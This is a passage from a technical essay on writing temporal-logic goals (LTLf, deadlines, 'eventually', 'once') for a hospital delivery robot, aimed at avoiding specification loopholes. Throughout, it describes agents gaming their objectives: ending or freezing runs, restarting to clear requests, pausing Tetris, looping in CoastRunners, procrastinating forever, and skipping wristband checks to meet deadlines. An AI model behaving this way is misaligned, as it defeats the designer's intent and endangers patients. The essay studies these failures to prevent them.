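An agent can also exploit the weak view. Eisner and colleagues compare truncation with a hardware reset, which cancels open obligations. If a robot can restart itself and the monitor treats a restart this way, the robot can clear every unanswered request by restarting.

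### One trace under each reading

Suppose a patient asks for a dose, the robot takes one step to reach the patient, hands the dose over, and the run ends. The trace is {r}, {}, {d}. The designer wanted exactly one handover and wrote ¬d U (d ∧ X G ¬d), which is explained in the discussion of "once". The only handover is at step 2, so the verdict depends on whether X G ¬d, "no handover from the next step on", is true at that step.

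| Reading | Verdict | What happens at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LTLf with strong next | false | There is no next step, so X G ¬d is false |
| LTLf with weak next | true | There is no next step, so Xw G ¬d is true |
| Last state repeated | false | The robot hands over a dose at every later step |
| "End" event appended | true | d is false at every later step |
| Unknown future | open | Another handover would make the formula false, and none would make it true |

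Monitoring tools can report the last verdict as "inconclusive". If the verdict has to be true or false, the formula is true under the weak view and false under the strong view.

The robot did the same thing in every row, and most people would say it did what the designer wanted. The two "false" verdicts result from where the trace ends. If the run lasts one step longer and the robot does nothing in that step, the trace is {r}, {}, {d}, {}, and the first four rows all give "true". This difference would do little harm here, since an agent trained with strong next would learn to wait one step after the handover. But with G(k → X k), the same oversight kept the robot out of its dock.

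### Formulas that keep their meaning

Some formulas can be moved safely between finite and infinite traces. De Giacomo and colleagues call a formula insensitive to infiniteness if, for every finite trace, it holds under LTLf exactly when it holds under LTL on the same trace followed by the "end" event repeated forever.

F d passes because the appended steps contain no handover, so they don't change whether one occurs. G ¬d, which prohibits handovers, passes for the same reason. G(r → F d) also passes, since no requests arrive after the end. G k fails because a robot that stays docked throughout the run satisfies it in LTLf, but k is false in all the appended steps. G F k and F G k fail for the same reason. Combining insensitive formulas with "not" and "and" gives another insensitive formula.

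Less obvious cases can be tested automatically. The test translates the formula into a version that explicitly ignores everything after the end, then uses an ordinary LTL checker to determine whether the original and the translation agree on all traces that end. De Giacomo and colleagues applied this to 18 patterns from Declare, a language for describing business processes, and reported that only one failed, G(a ≡ X ¬b). This pattern is supposed to stop task b from coming immediately after task a. With strong next, it also forbids a from being the last task of the run, a problem that using weak next fixes.

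At least one more pattern seems to need the same repair. In the robot's terms, "alternate precedence" requires a separate request before each handover:

(¬d W r) ∧ G(d → X(¬d W r)).

De Giacomo and colleagues list it as insensitive. But the finite trace {r}, {d} violates it because no step follows the handover. The same trace satisfies it once "end" is appended. Their "alternate succession" pattern contains this formula and fails on the same trace. A designer should therefore test the exact formula, including its version of "next", rather than rely on a pattern's name.

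Passing the test also has a limited meaning, because it only compares traces that end. Let v mean that the robot is visiting a ward, and take a patrol between dock and ward:

F k ∧ G(k → F v) ∧ G(v → F k) ∧ G ¬(k ∧ v).

A robot that alternates for ever satisfies this formula. No finite trace can, because after the last visit to either place the robot must still visit the other. De Giacomo and colleagues use a formula of this form and note that it is insensitive, so a finite patrol still fails to satisfy it after an end event is added. They also use it to expose a mistake in the planning literature, where some researchers had taken an automaton built for infinite traces and treated its accepting states as the final states for finite ones. For this formula, the automaton for infinite traces has accepting states, but the correct automaton for finite traces accepts nothing.

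### When the agent controls the ending

So far, the agent has not chosen when the run ends. If it can choose, ending the run is another way to satisfy the formula.

Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025), in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, study two-player games with LTLf goals and explicitly allow only strategies that end every run after finitely many steps. A player ends the run by leaving its next action undefined, and it may do so in the first state. They use this to show that a player can always secure an outcome no worse than the starting position.

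In one example, a drone has goals such as F d₁ ∧ G ¬o, where d₁ is the delivery of a package and o is something that must never happen. Stopping at the start fails this goal because the package is still undelivered. If the goal were only G ¬o, stopping at the start would satisfy it whenever o is false in the first state.

Adding an "eventually" doesn't always help, because it may apply only under a condition that the agent can avoid. Suppose that 20 patients ask for a dose during a shift, and that the robot answers each request independently with probability 0.98. If it works the whole shift, it satisfies G(r → F d) with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. If it can end the run before the first request, it can satisfy the formula with probability 1. An optimiser would therefore switch the robot off, and would do the same with a more reliable robot if there were any chance of failure.

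Reading the formula over infinite traces removes this incentive, as long as the labelling function still records requests after the robot has switched itself off. But an agent can still use the related trick of freezing the process. In 2013 Tom Murphy wrote a program that played Nintendo games by searching for inputs that improved its objectives. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game and left it paused. If l means that the game is lost, this behaviour satisfies G ¬l even on an infinite trace, because the game is never lost.

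In another old case, an agent playing the game Road Runner died in level 1 to avoid losing in level 2. An "always" goal that forbids only losses in level 2 allows this, because every run that never reaches level 2 satisfies it. Neither program was given a temporal formula, but both found the kind of behaviour that an "always" goal permits on its own.

One repair is to add a condition that only a full run can meet. Let s mean that the shift is over, according to the hospital's clock. In LTLf, G(r → F d) ∧ F s fails if the robot ends the run early. The formula also fails if the robot freezes in its dock until the shift is over and leaves any request unanswered. The repair works only if the robot can't interfere with the clock. A clock inside a simulation that the agent can pause wouldn't work, because the agent could keep s from ever becoming true. A trainer who cuts off such a run has to count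 it as a failure rather than discard it.

### Choosing a reading and noticing a wrong one

The choice depends mainly on why the trace ends and on what its propositions describe:

| Situation | Suitable reading |
|---|---|
| The task has a real end that the agent doesn't control, such as the end of a shift | LTLf, with strong next only where another step must exist |
| The plan ends, nothing changes afterwards, and the propositions describe states | Last state repeated |
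| The task ends and the propositions describe actions | LTLf, or LTL with an "end" event appended |
| The task continues but the recording stops | LTL on infinite traces, with a stated view of truncated runs |

If the agent can end or freeze the run, none of these readings is enough without a further requirement such as F s.

LTLf suits the hospital robot if it works a nightly shift with a fixed closing time, but not if it works around the clock, even if its trainers divide its experience into hour-long episodes. Under LTLf, the round-the-clock robot would learn that only its position at the end of the hour matters for G F k, and that it cannot fulfil requests made in the last few minutes.

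Simple tests often reveal a wrong choice. The designer can append one idle step to a good run and see whether the verdict changes, as it did for the single handover. If the verdict changes, the formula probably contains a strong next that should be weak, or the software is repeating an action as if it were a state. If no finite run can satisfy the goal, the designer may have described an endless task such as a patrol, or used strong next in a rule like G(k → X k).

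Other signs appear only in the agent's behaviour. Runs may get shorter as training continues, the robot may restart whenever requests pile up, or it may return to its dock only just before the run ends. These signs are easy to overlook when the score is high, so it helps to record how long each run lasted and who ended it.

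## Writing "eventually" so that the agent acts

A hospital robot that works around the clock has no last step at which an unmet "eventually" goal fails. It can then satisfy the goal but defeat its purpose by putting the act off, leaving longer and longer gaps between acts that it should repeat, or undoing the act afterwards. Designers can fix each of these problems, but every fix makes the goal harder to achieve or requires them to know more about the ward.

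### Why waiting can look optimal

No finite wait violates F d, so a planner that compares actions one step at a time may find nothing wrong with waiting. Suppose the robot is standing beside the patient with a dose. It can act, which hands over the dose for certain, or wait, which leaves everything as it is. Let V be the value of this situation, meaning the highest probability of satisfying F d from here. The Bellman equation sets the value of a situation equal to the value of the best action in it. Acting is worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever the next situation is worth, which is V again:

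V = max(1, V)

The only probability that solves this equation is V = 1, which is correct, so both actions have the optimal value 1. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains the value of an action as the result of playing it once and then acting optimally. A robot that waits once and then hands over the dose satisfies F d. But a robot that chooses "wait" at every step never hands over the dose, even though each choice is optimal. Its probability of satisfying F d is 0, which makes this the worst possible policy.

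The equation for the policy of always waiting is V = V, which every probability solves. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) stresses that equations of this kind can have many solutions and that the true probability is the smallest, which here is 0. A program that settles on a larger solution reports a positive probability for a handover that never happens.

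This can turn the tie into a preference for waiting. Suppose the handover works with probability 0.9, and otherwise the dose falls on the floor and the patient never gets one. The equation becomes V = max(0.9, V), and every number from 0.9 to 1 solves it. A program that starts from the guess V = 0 raises it to 0.9 and stays there. If it starts from V = 1, it compares 1 for waiting with 0.9 for acting, so it waits and its guess stays at 1. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes the general pattern, in which iteration from 0 converges to the true value, while iteration from 1 approximates the largest solution. Designers of learning programs sometimes choose high starting values to encourage exploration.

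The trouble comes from end components, which are groups of situations in which the agent can remain for ever. Without them, the equation has only one solution. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) describes a way of removing end components without changing the true values. It merges those with no exit into a single failed state and shrinks each of the others to a single state. In the example, this deletes "wait" and leaves only "act". The method needs a model of where each action leads, which a learning agent usually starts without.

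Breaking ties in favour of acting doesn't help if waiting improves the odds. In a system with finitely many states, some policy always achieves the highest probability of reaching a target, but with infinitely many states such a policy may not exist. *Greatest Fixed Points of Probabilistic Min/Max Polynomial Equations* (2015) gives an example in which objects multiply at random. Acting at once reaches the target with probability 1/3, each delay raises the probability towards 1/2, and delaying for ever gives 0. No strategy attains 1/2, because one more delay would improve on any strategy that eventually acts.

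### The procrastination paradox

An agent that reasons about its own future can end up in the same endless wait. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, an unchanged copy of it faces the same choice at the next step.

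In their formal version, the agent presses the button by default. It departs from this only if it finds a proof, in some mathematical theory T, that waiting is at least as good. Suppose that T also contains an axiom of trust, which says that whatever a successor proves in T is true. The agent can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose I wait. At the next step, my successor will either press the button or wait.
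2. If it waits, it must have proved in T that waiting is at least as good as pressing, and therefore that somebody will press the button later.
3. By the axiom of trust, what it has proved is true, so somebody will press the button in this case too.
4. Somebody will press the button either way, so waiting is as good as pressing.

The agent now has the proof it needs, so it waits. Its successor is in the same position, constructs the same proof and also waits. Because every agent in the series has a proof that some agent will press the button, none of them ever presses it.

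The problem seems to come from the axiom of trust. Applied to 0 = 1, the axiom implies that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, it follows that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this strength that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything. Without the axiom, the agent presses the button, but it can't approve obviously safe changes to itself because it can't show that a successor using T will reason correctly. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by Martin Löb. They conclude that a good way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

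One attempt is to let each agent trust a different theory from its own. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about endless series of such theories that include the usual axioms of arithmetic. If each theory proves that the next one is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model satisfies the axioms but contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on). In such a model, "somebody presses the button at some step" can be true because the step is one of the extra numbers, even though nobody presses it at any ordinary step. A series of this kind can avoid contradiction, but its theories are unsound, as Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*,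 points out about an earlier construction. So consistency alone doesn't ensure that "eventually" refers to a step that the agents will ever reach.

The paradox also arises without formal proofs. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program itself consults the oracle. Let bᵢ be the probability that agent i or a later agent presses the button. Agent i must press if bᵢ₊₁ is below 1 and may do as it likes if bᵢ₊₁ equals 1. If bᵢ were below 1, bᵢ₊₁ would be too, since it covers fewer agents. Agent i would then have to press, which would make bᵢ equal to 1, a contradiction. So the oracle must report 1 for every agent.

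However, these rules don't require any agent to press the button. If nobody does, the rule connecting the probabilities reduces to bᵢ = bᵢ₊₁, which holds when every bᵢ is 1. The oracle can then consistently report that each agent will leave the button alone and that somebody will certainly press it. As with the equation V = V, the rule allows a value of 1 even though the true value is 0.

A common reply is that the argument is a recursion without a base case. Each agent's conclusion depends on the next agent's, and the chain never reaches an agent that can be shown to press without relying on another. In a discussion of the liar paradox, Friedman (2002), *Another easy solution does not work*, made the general point that a definition fails if each case refers to another and the references never end. His example uses the rule f(n) = f(n + 1) + 1. No function with non-negative integer values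 can obey this rule throughout, because its values would have to fall by 1 forever. Friedman considered this a straightforward mathematical matter with no delicate philosophical issues.

The reply is right about which step is faulty and how to avoid the paradox. If the chain of agents has to end, the last one can't pass the task on, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares discuss a series in which an agent using theory T₇ trusts only agents using T₆, which trust only agents using T₅, and so on down to T₀. The series has a base case, but it can justify only seven rewrites. People who want an AI system to improve itself indefinitely need each version to have good grounds for trusting the next, and the reply doesn't identify any. A base case also doesn't make any agent act early. If the chain has a million agents and the goal places no value on acting sooner, the first 999,999 may all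 wait.

Fallenstein and Soares found a more promising route by limiting what an agent takes on trust. It uses an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which trusts the next only on certain claims, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" for every t. If the environment is computable, an algorithm can check such a claim for any particular t. "Somebody will press the button by step 100" has this form, but "Somebody will eventually press the button" doesn't, because nothing that happens by any particular t can refute it. Trust can therefore extend to safety properties without extending to liveness properties, and adding a deadline turns the button goal from a liveness property into a safety property.

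They said that finding a fully satisfying solution was still an open problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) blocks Löb's theorem by dropping a standard assumption about knowledge, so that the agents it models don't always know whether they know something. By Fallenstein and Soares' standard, such a logic would also have to be tested on the button.

How much this matters for a real robot is uncertain. Fallenstein and Soares grant that it is unrealistic for agents to rely on formal logic to reason about their environment, and many people find the infinite chain off-putting. But the two-action example doesn't need proofs or self-rewriting successors. It needs only a goal that doesn't depend on when it is achieved and a program that evaluates waiting today by assuming it will choose better tomorrow.

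### Deadlines

The most direct repair is to specify how long the agent may take. Metric temporal logic (MTL) does this by attaching a time interval to each operator. F[0,12] d is true at a step if there is a handover at that step or within the next twelve, so G(r → F[0,12] d) requires a handover within twelve steps of every request. This is a safety property, since any violation can be detected once the twelve steps have passed. Discounting, which makes delayed rewards smaller, changes the reward rather than the formula.

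When time moves in steps, a deadline only abbreviates a longer formula. F[0,2] d, for example, means d ∨ X(d ∨ X d). But if events can happen at any moment on a continuous clock, no algorithm can decide, for every MTL formula, whether some infinite timed run satisfies it.

A deadline also gives the robot a reason to start early if it might run late. Suppose each attempt at a handover takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.9, and the robot can keep trying. Under F d, starting now and starting next week both succeed with probability 1. If there is time for only three attempts, starting at once succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, and wasting one step lowers this to 0.99. With time for ten attempts, wasting a step lowers the probability of success by less than one in a billion, a difference too small for a learning agent to detect. A generous deadline may therefore have almost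 no effect until it is close.

If acting carries a penalty, the agent may even prefer to act late. Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith (2025), in *It’s Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, study agents that must together perform a penalised action a certain number of times within a fixed number of steps. Each agent aims to get the task completed while doing as little of it as possible. They found that the agents tended to delay the work, which they compare to procrastination. The penalty is why their agents delay, but F d permits delay even without one.

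A tight deadline has worse effects. Suppose the robot normally checks the patient's wristband before it hands over a dose. The trip with the check takes 8 steps if the lift is free and 12 if it is busy. Skipping the check saves 3 steps, so the trip takes 5 or 9, but the robot then gives the dose to the wrong patient in 4% of cases. The lift is free 70% of the time, and the labelling function records d whoever receives the dose. The table shows the probability of meeting various deadlines:

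| Deadline in steps | Always check | Never check | Behaviour with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Anything, including staying in the dock |
| 6 | 0 | 0.7 | Skip the check when the lift is free |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Check or skip |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1 | Skip the check when the lift is busy |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | Check or skip |

With a deadline of 4 steps, every policy scores 0, so the robot has no reason to leave its dock. A deadline of 6 or 10 steps rewards skipping the check, but a deadline of 8 steps doesn't, so extending the deadline can make things worse. Even a deadline of 12 steps only makes trips with and without the check equally good. If the check matters, the formula has to require it, for example with the added condition G(d → c), where c means that the robot has checked the wristband. The best possible score with a 10-step deadline is then 0.7, and the designer can see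 that the deadline and the check conflict.

Once twelve steps have passed after a request without a handover, G(r → F[0,12] d) is false whatever happens next, so the robot gains nothing by bringing the dose late or by answering any other request for the rest of the run. A robot that meets each of 20 deadlines in a shift with probability 0.98 misses at least one in about a third of shifts. A score that gives some credit for late deliveries would be better for patients who are still waiting.

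### Visits that become rarer and rarer

G F k requires the robot to return to the dock repeatedly for the pharmacist's stock checks, but sets no limit on the time between visits. Suppose the robot docks at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling the step number each time. It docks 11 times in the first 1,024 steps, but only 10 more times by step 1,048,576, and the last gap between visits is more than half a million steps. The trace still satisfies G F k because the robot always returns eventually.

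An agent has a reason to do this if docking uses up any resource. Suppose each visit uses one unit of energy and the designer asks for the lowest long-run energy use per step that still satisfies G F k. Docking every 100 steps uses 0.01 units per step, and docking every 1,000 steps uses 0.001. Docking each time the step number doubles drives the average towards 0, so it uses less energy in the long run than any regular schedule. A robot with limited memory in a fully predictable building can't keep doubling the gap, because it must eventually repeat itself, but it can still choose a regular gap that is far too long for the pharmacist.

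G F[0,100] k would rule this out, but the designer may not know that 100 is the right number. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi proposed an operator called prompt-eventually, which requires some bound without specifying it. *Prompt Delay* (2016) defines the formula Fₚ φ, for a bound n, as true at a step if φ is true at that step or within the next n steps. The formula as a whole is satisfied if a single n works throughout the trace. G Fₚ k therefore allows docking every 100 steps, with n = 100, but not the doubling schedule, whose gaps eventually exceed any n.

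G F k lets the permitted wait differ each time, whereas G Fₚ k requires a single limit, chosen in advance, for all the waits. For a single handover on a single trace, Fₚ d is true exactly when F d is, because the bound can be whatever step the robot delivers at. If it delivers at step ten million, n = 10,000,000 works. Fₚ adds something to a one-off goal only if the same bound has to cover every run the robot might produce. Even then the bound can be any finite length, so a designer who wants a dose before morning still has to specify that deadline.

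*Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2018) notes that Prompt-LTL, the logic with the operator Fₚ, excludes negation and implication. *Prompt Delay* allows negation of single propositions, and implication if its "if" part doesn't contain Fₚ, so G(r → Fₚ d) is acceptable. These restrictions make sense because a larger n makes Fₚ d easier to satisfy but its negation harder, so a formula containing both could become false as n grew.

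Finding a good bound also takes a lot of computation. *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time* (2015) shows that the best bound can be approximated in doubly exponential time when building a controller that must succeed whatever its surroundings do. Building such a controller for ordinary LTL already takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. For other problems, though, the prompt version can behave differently from the ordinary one. *Fairness and promptness in Muller formulas* (Tible, Oualhadj and Varacca, 2022) studies a fragment of LTL for which checking that all runs satisfy a formula and checking that almost all do have different complexities, and shows that the prompt version of the fragment doesn't have the same algorithmic properties.

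Other users of the building can make a time bound impossible to guarantee. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) deals with processes that take turns, and points out that if the schedule can delay a process without limit, nobody can in general guarantee promptness. The robot faces the same problem if it shares a lift that others may occupy for any length of time.

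Chance has a similar effect. The robot described earlier succeeds on each attempt with probability 0.9, so a given request needs more than n attempts with probability 0.1ⁿ, which is one in a million for n = 6. But if requests keep coming for ever, then for every n, some request will need more than n attempts with probability 1. G(r → Fₚ d) therefore has probability 0 even for a robot that always tries at once, while G(r → F d) has probability 1. An agent that maximises the probability of the prompt formula would have no reason to prefer the best robot to one that never leaves its dock. A fixed deadline has the same problem over an endless run, so both repairs need either a finite period of work or a score that tolerates occasional lateness.

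### Taking the dose back

Once a handover has occurred, F d is true for good. If the robot then takes the dose out of the patient's hand and carries it back to the dock, the formula remains satisfied. It describes an event, and the designer cared about the state that the event was supposed to produce. Let p mean that the patient has received a dose and the robot has not taken it back. Three formulas say different things about p:

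| What happens | F p | G F p | F G p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot gives the dose, then takes it back for good | true | false | false |
| The robot gives the dose and takes it back, over and over | true | true | false |
| The robot gives the dose and leaves it with the patient | true | true | true |

F G p implies G F p, which implies F p. G F p and F G p differ only on infinite traces, because on finite ones both mean that p holds at the last step. For the dose, the designer wants F G p, a "reach and stay" formula. G F p suits tasks that should recur, such as docking, but here it would let the robot keep giving the patient the dose and taking it back for ever.

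A trainer who sees one handover knows that F p is true, but no finite observation can confirm or refute the stronger formula, F G p. The robot can still delay for any finite time, or take the dose back any finite number of times, before leaving it with the patient. The stricter ¬p U G p forbids taking the dose back, and a monitor can report a violation as soon as p turns false again. But if the robot delivers the wrong medicine and a nurse tells it to take the dose back, obeying violates the formula permanently. F G p allows the correction, provided that a dose eventually stays with the patient.

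"For ever" is also demanding when sensors are unreliable. If a faulty sensor reports p as false with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of what the robot does, the chance of 1,000 steps without a false report is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the chance of an endless stretch without one is 0. Every policy then has probability 0 of satisfying F G p, so the agent has no reason to deliver the dose. A robot that delivers the dose and leaves it alone would satisfy the weaker goal G F p with probability 1, but so would one that keeps taking it back.

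The state usually only needs to last for as long as it matters. If a patient needs up to 30 steps to swallow a dose, F G[0,30] p requires p to hold at some step and for the next 30. The probability of no false report in a stretch of 31 steps is 0.999³¹, or about 0.97, and if a false report spoils one stretch, a later one can satisfy the formula. A trainer can also confirm after a finite time that the formula has been satisfied. Adding a deadline gives F[0,12] G[0,30] p, which requires the patient to have the dose within 12 steps and keep it for at least 30 more.

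Applying this formula to every request would create a new loophole. After the patient swallows the first dose, p stays true, so under G(r → F[0,12] G[0,30] p), all of that patient's later requests count as answered. The robot could deliver one dose and ignore the patient from then on. A state such as p can show that a dose arrived and stayed, but not how many doses the robot has handed over. A goal about repeated requests therefore also has to refer to each handover.

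## Writing "once": at least, at most and exactly once

A doctor who prescribes a single dose cares about the number of handovers, which formulas such as F p and F G p do not limit. The natural English word here is "once", but it has several meanings. "If you have once had measles, you are immune" means at least once, "this ticket admits you once" means at most once, and "take this tablet once" means exactly once. In "once the robot has docked", the word means "after".

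### A formula for each meaning

Suppose every step of a handover takes the robot some effort. The table gives the trace that satisfies each formula with the least effort. As before, the last step shown repeats forever.

| Meaning | Formula | Cheapest satisfying trace |
|---|---|---|
| At least once | F d | {d} {k} |
| At most once | G(d → X G ¬d) | {k} |
| Exactly once | F d ∧ G(d → X G ¬d) | {d} {k} |
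| At most one unbroken interval | G(d → (d W G ¬d)) | {k} |
| At some time in the past | O d, judged at step i | Any trace with a single handover at or before step i |

F d sets no upper limit on how often d holds, so Greenman and colleagues (2022) paraphrase F(x) as "x holds at least once". The formula for "at most once" requires every handover to be the last. A robot that never leaves its dock satisfies it, so a designer who writes only this half of "exactly once" will get an idle robot if handovers carry any penalty.

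"Exactly once" is the conjunction of "at least once" and "at most once". An equivalent formula is ¬d U (d ∧ X G ¬d), which requires the robot to make a handover at some step. The ¬d before U rules out earlier handovers, and X G ¬d rules out later ones. On traces that end, both the conjunction and this formula need the weak next.

The past operator O is defined so that O d is true at a step if d is true at that step or any earlier one. Logicians often read O d aloud as "once d". It is useful in rules such as G(k → O d), "the robot may dock only once it has handed over a dose". After one handover, this rule never restricts the robot again. A robot that never docks also satisfies the rule, even if it delivers nothing.

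These formulas count handovers over the whole run. If the robot serves twenty patients, the designer needs a separate proposition for each, or a rule that restarts the count with each request, such as the "alternate precedence" pattern.

LTL has no counter, so larger numbers need longer formulas. "At least twice" is F(d ∧ X F d), and "at most twice" is G(d → X G(d → X G ¬d)). In the 2024 survey by Greenman and colleagues, two answers from the expert symposium gave F(blue) U F(blue) for "blue is on in at least two states". One blue state at any time satisfies that formula, because it makes the right-hand F(blue) true at step 0 and U then requires nothing more.

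### Why the common formula accepts five doses

F(d ∧ X G ¬d), the common mistaken formula for "exactly once", accepts this trace with five doses:

{d} {k} {d} {k} {d} {k} {d} {k} {d} {k}

The fifth handover, at step 8, satisfies the part under F, and the formula places no condition on steps 0 to 7. The correct formula, F d ∧ G(d → X G ¬d), applies the same test, that no later handover occurs, to every handover. The first one, at step 0, fails because another follows at step 2.

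On infinite traces, the mistaken formula means that there is at least one handover but only finitely many. This is a liveness property, so a monitor can never report a violation, because the robot could still stop after any number of doses. With the correct formula, the monitor can report a violation as soon as the second handover happens. On finite traces, the mistaken formula with weak next is equivalent to F d, because any finite trace that contains a handover has a last handover.

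Greenman and colleagues call this type of error "Implicit Prefix" because the author describes the end of the trace correctly but leaves the beginning unconstrained. They suggest that software could help by showing traces whose early steps meet some, but not all, of the conditions under F. Here, one such trace could be {d} {k} {d} {k}.

### Steps, intervals and events

The correct formula has a problem of its own. Suppose that the robot needs three steps to place a dose in a patient's hand, and that d is true throughout:

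{k} {d} {d} {d} {k}

G(d → X G ¬d) is false here because d is true at both step 1 and step 2. The formula counts time steps at which d is true, whereas most people would count one handover. Training on this formula would push an agent to make d true for only one step, perhaps by dropping the dose in the patient's lap. The result also depends on how often engineers record the movement. If they record it every three seconds instead of every second, the same movement may take up only one step and satisfy the formula.

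Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, chose a different meaning. PDDL3 is a language for describing planning problems, which they extended for the fifth International Planning Competition. Its at-most-once constraint allows a condition to be true during at most one unbroken interval, which can last several states. In LTL this is G(d → (d W G ¬d)), which means that once d becomes true, it stays true either forever or until it becomes false for good. The three-step handover satisfies this formula. Adding F d gives "exactly one interval".

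This meaning suits PDDL3 because its constraints describe states, not actions. One of Gerevini and Long's informal examples is that no truck should visit any destination more than once. A truck may stay at a depot through many states while other trucks move, so counting states would treat one visit as many. Gerevini and Long saw value in also letting constraints refer to actions, but left this out of that version of the language.

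If the hospital robot passes five doses to a patient without withdrawing its gripper, d may stay true the whole time, and the five doses then count as one interval. Conversely, if a faulty sensor makes d briefly turn false in the middle of a proper handover, one interval becomes two, and the formula is permanently false.

The designer can instead define a proposition e that is true only at the step when a dose leaves the gripper. F e ∧ G(e → X G ¬e) then requires exactly one dose, however long the handover takes. The labelling function, rather than the formula, now has to distinguish the event from the state, so it must recognise the moment of release reliably. As a rough guide, events suit things the robot dispenses, and intervals suit places it visits or conditions it maintains.

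Gerevini and Long also let a planner break a constraint in exchange for a penalty, which depends on how the constraint is worded. A single preference that no patient gets more than one dose carries the same penalty whether the planner overdoses one patient or twenty. With a separate preference for each patient, the penalties add up. Even then, the penalty depends only on whether each preference holds, so any doses after a patient's second add nothing to it.

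### Paying only for the first time

A reward has to say what a second handover is worth as well as a first. In 1996, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, attached rewards to formulas about the past, on the grounds that an agent should earn rewards for what has actually happened. Their scheme pays a fixed amount at every step at which the formula is true. Besides O, it uses two other operators:

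- **Previously**, Y φ, is true when there was a previous step and φ was true at it.
- **Since**, φ S ψ, is true when ψ was true at some step up to now and φ has been true at every step after that one.

Consider the trace {r} {d} {d} {d} {k} {d}, stopping at the last step shown. After one request, the robot makes a three-step handover and later a second, shorter one. With a reward of 1 point, their formulas pay as follows:

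| Formula | Pays for | Total |
|---|---|---|
| d | Every step of every handover | 4 |
| d ∧ ¬Y d | The first step of each handover | 2 |
| d ∧ ¬Y O d | The first step of the first handover | 1 |
| O d | Every step from the first handover on | 5 |
| d ∧ O r | Every step of a handover after any request | 4 |
| d ∧ Y(¬d S r) | The first step of a handover after each request | 1 |

The plain reward d encourages the robot to hand over doses as often and for as long as it can. Requiring an earlier request, as in d ∧ O r, hardly helps, because after one request every later handover earns the reward. The last formula rewards the robot at most once per request.

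Bacchus and colleagues describe d ∧ ¬Y O d as the strictest way to reward a single achievement and O d as more generous. Over an endless run with discounting, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ below 1, both rank the robot's policies in the same order. If the first handover is at step t, the strict reward is worth γᵗ and the generous one is worth γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + …, which equals γᵗ/(1 − γ). The generous reward is therefore always 1/(1 − γ) times the strict one, or 100 times at γ = 0.99. The choice between them matters only when the designer adds other rewards or penalties.

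Under either reward, a second dose earns nothing extra and loses nothing, so any small benefit from another handover, such as getting rid of the dose's weight, is enough to make the agent give one. To forbid this, the designer needs to penalise the start of each new handover after the first, using the formula d ∧ ¬Y d ∧ Y O d. Without ¬Y d, the formula would also penalise the second and third steps of the first handover.

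The robot also needs to remember whether it has already delivered. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and has not yet received it. If the robot's state records just current requests and deliveries, the reward depends on history that the state leaves out. A robot that acts only on such a state must treat the first dose and the second alike. Bacchus and colleagues' algorithm solves this by attaching to each state a formula that tracks the relevant history. For a first-time reward, that history is just whether a handover has occurred.

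### When every repetition pays

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a well-known case of rewarding repetition. An agent was trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing.

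The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

The targets were meant to encourage the boat along the way, but it scored every time it hit one. Suppose finishing gave 20 points once and each target gave one point per hit. Seven circles would score 21 points, and every further circle would add three more. DeepMind (2020) describes the target points as a shaping reward, which rewards intermediate steps and is supposed to make the real objective easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based, meaning roughly that they reward changes in a measure of progress. Under a potential-based reward, a boat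 that returned to its starting point would score nothing for the circle, apart from the effect of discounting, because it would have made no net progress.

If each target gave points only the first time the boat hit it, the lagoon would be worth three points in total, and the boat would have to go elsewhere for more. Repeated circling would then earn nothing, but the boat could still drift about after the last target without crossing the finish line. Hahn and colleagues' remedy requires the boat to finish eventually, but still lets it circle for a long time first. A designer who wants to prevent both long circling and failure to finish would need both rules.

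### Successes the robot cannot see

So far, the robot has known when a handover succeeded. Suppose now that it passes doses through a hatch into an isolation room and can't see whether the patient gets them. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4, independently of the others, and d is true only when the patient actually receives a dose. The probability of exactly one success in n attempts is n × 0.4 × 0.6ⁿ⁻¹:

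| Attempts | No dose | Exactly one | Two or more | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.432 | 0.352 | 0.784 |
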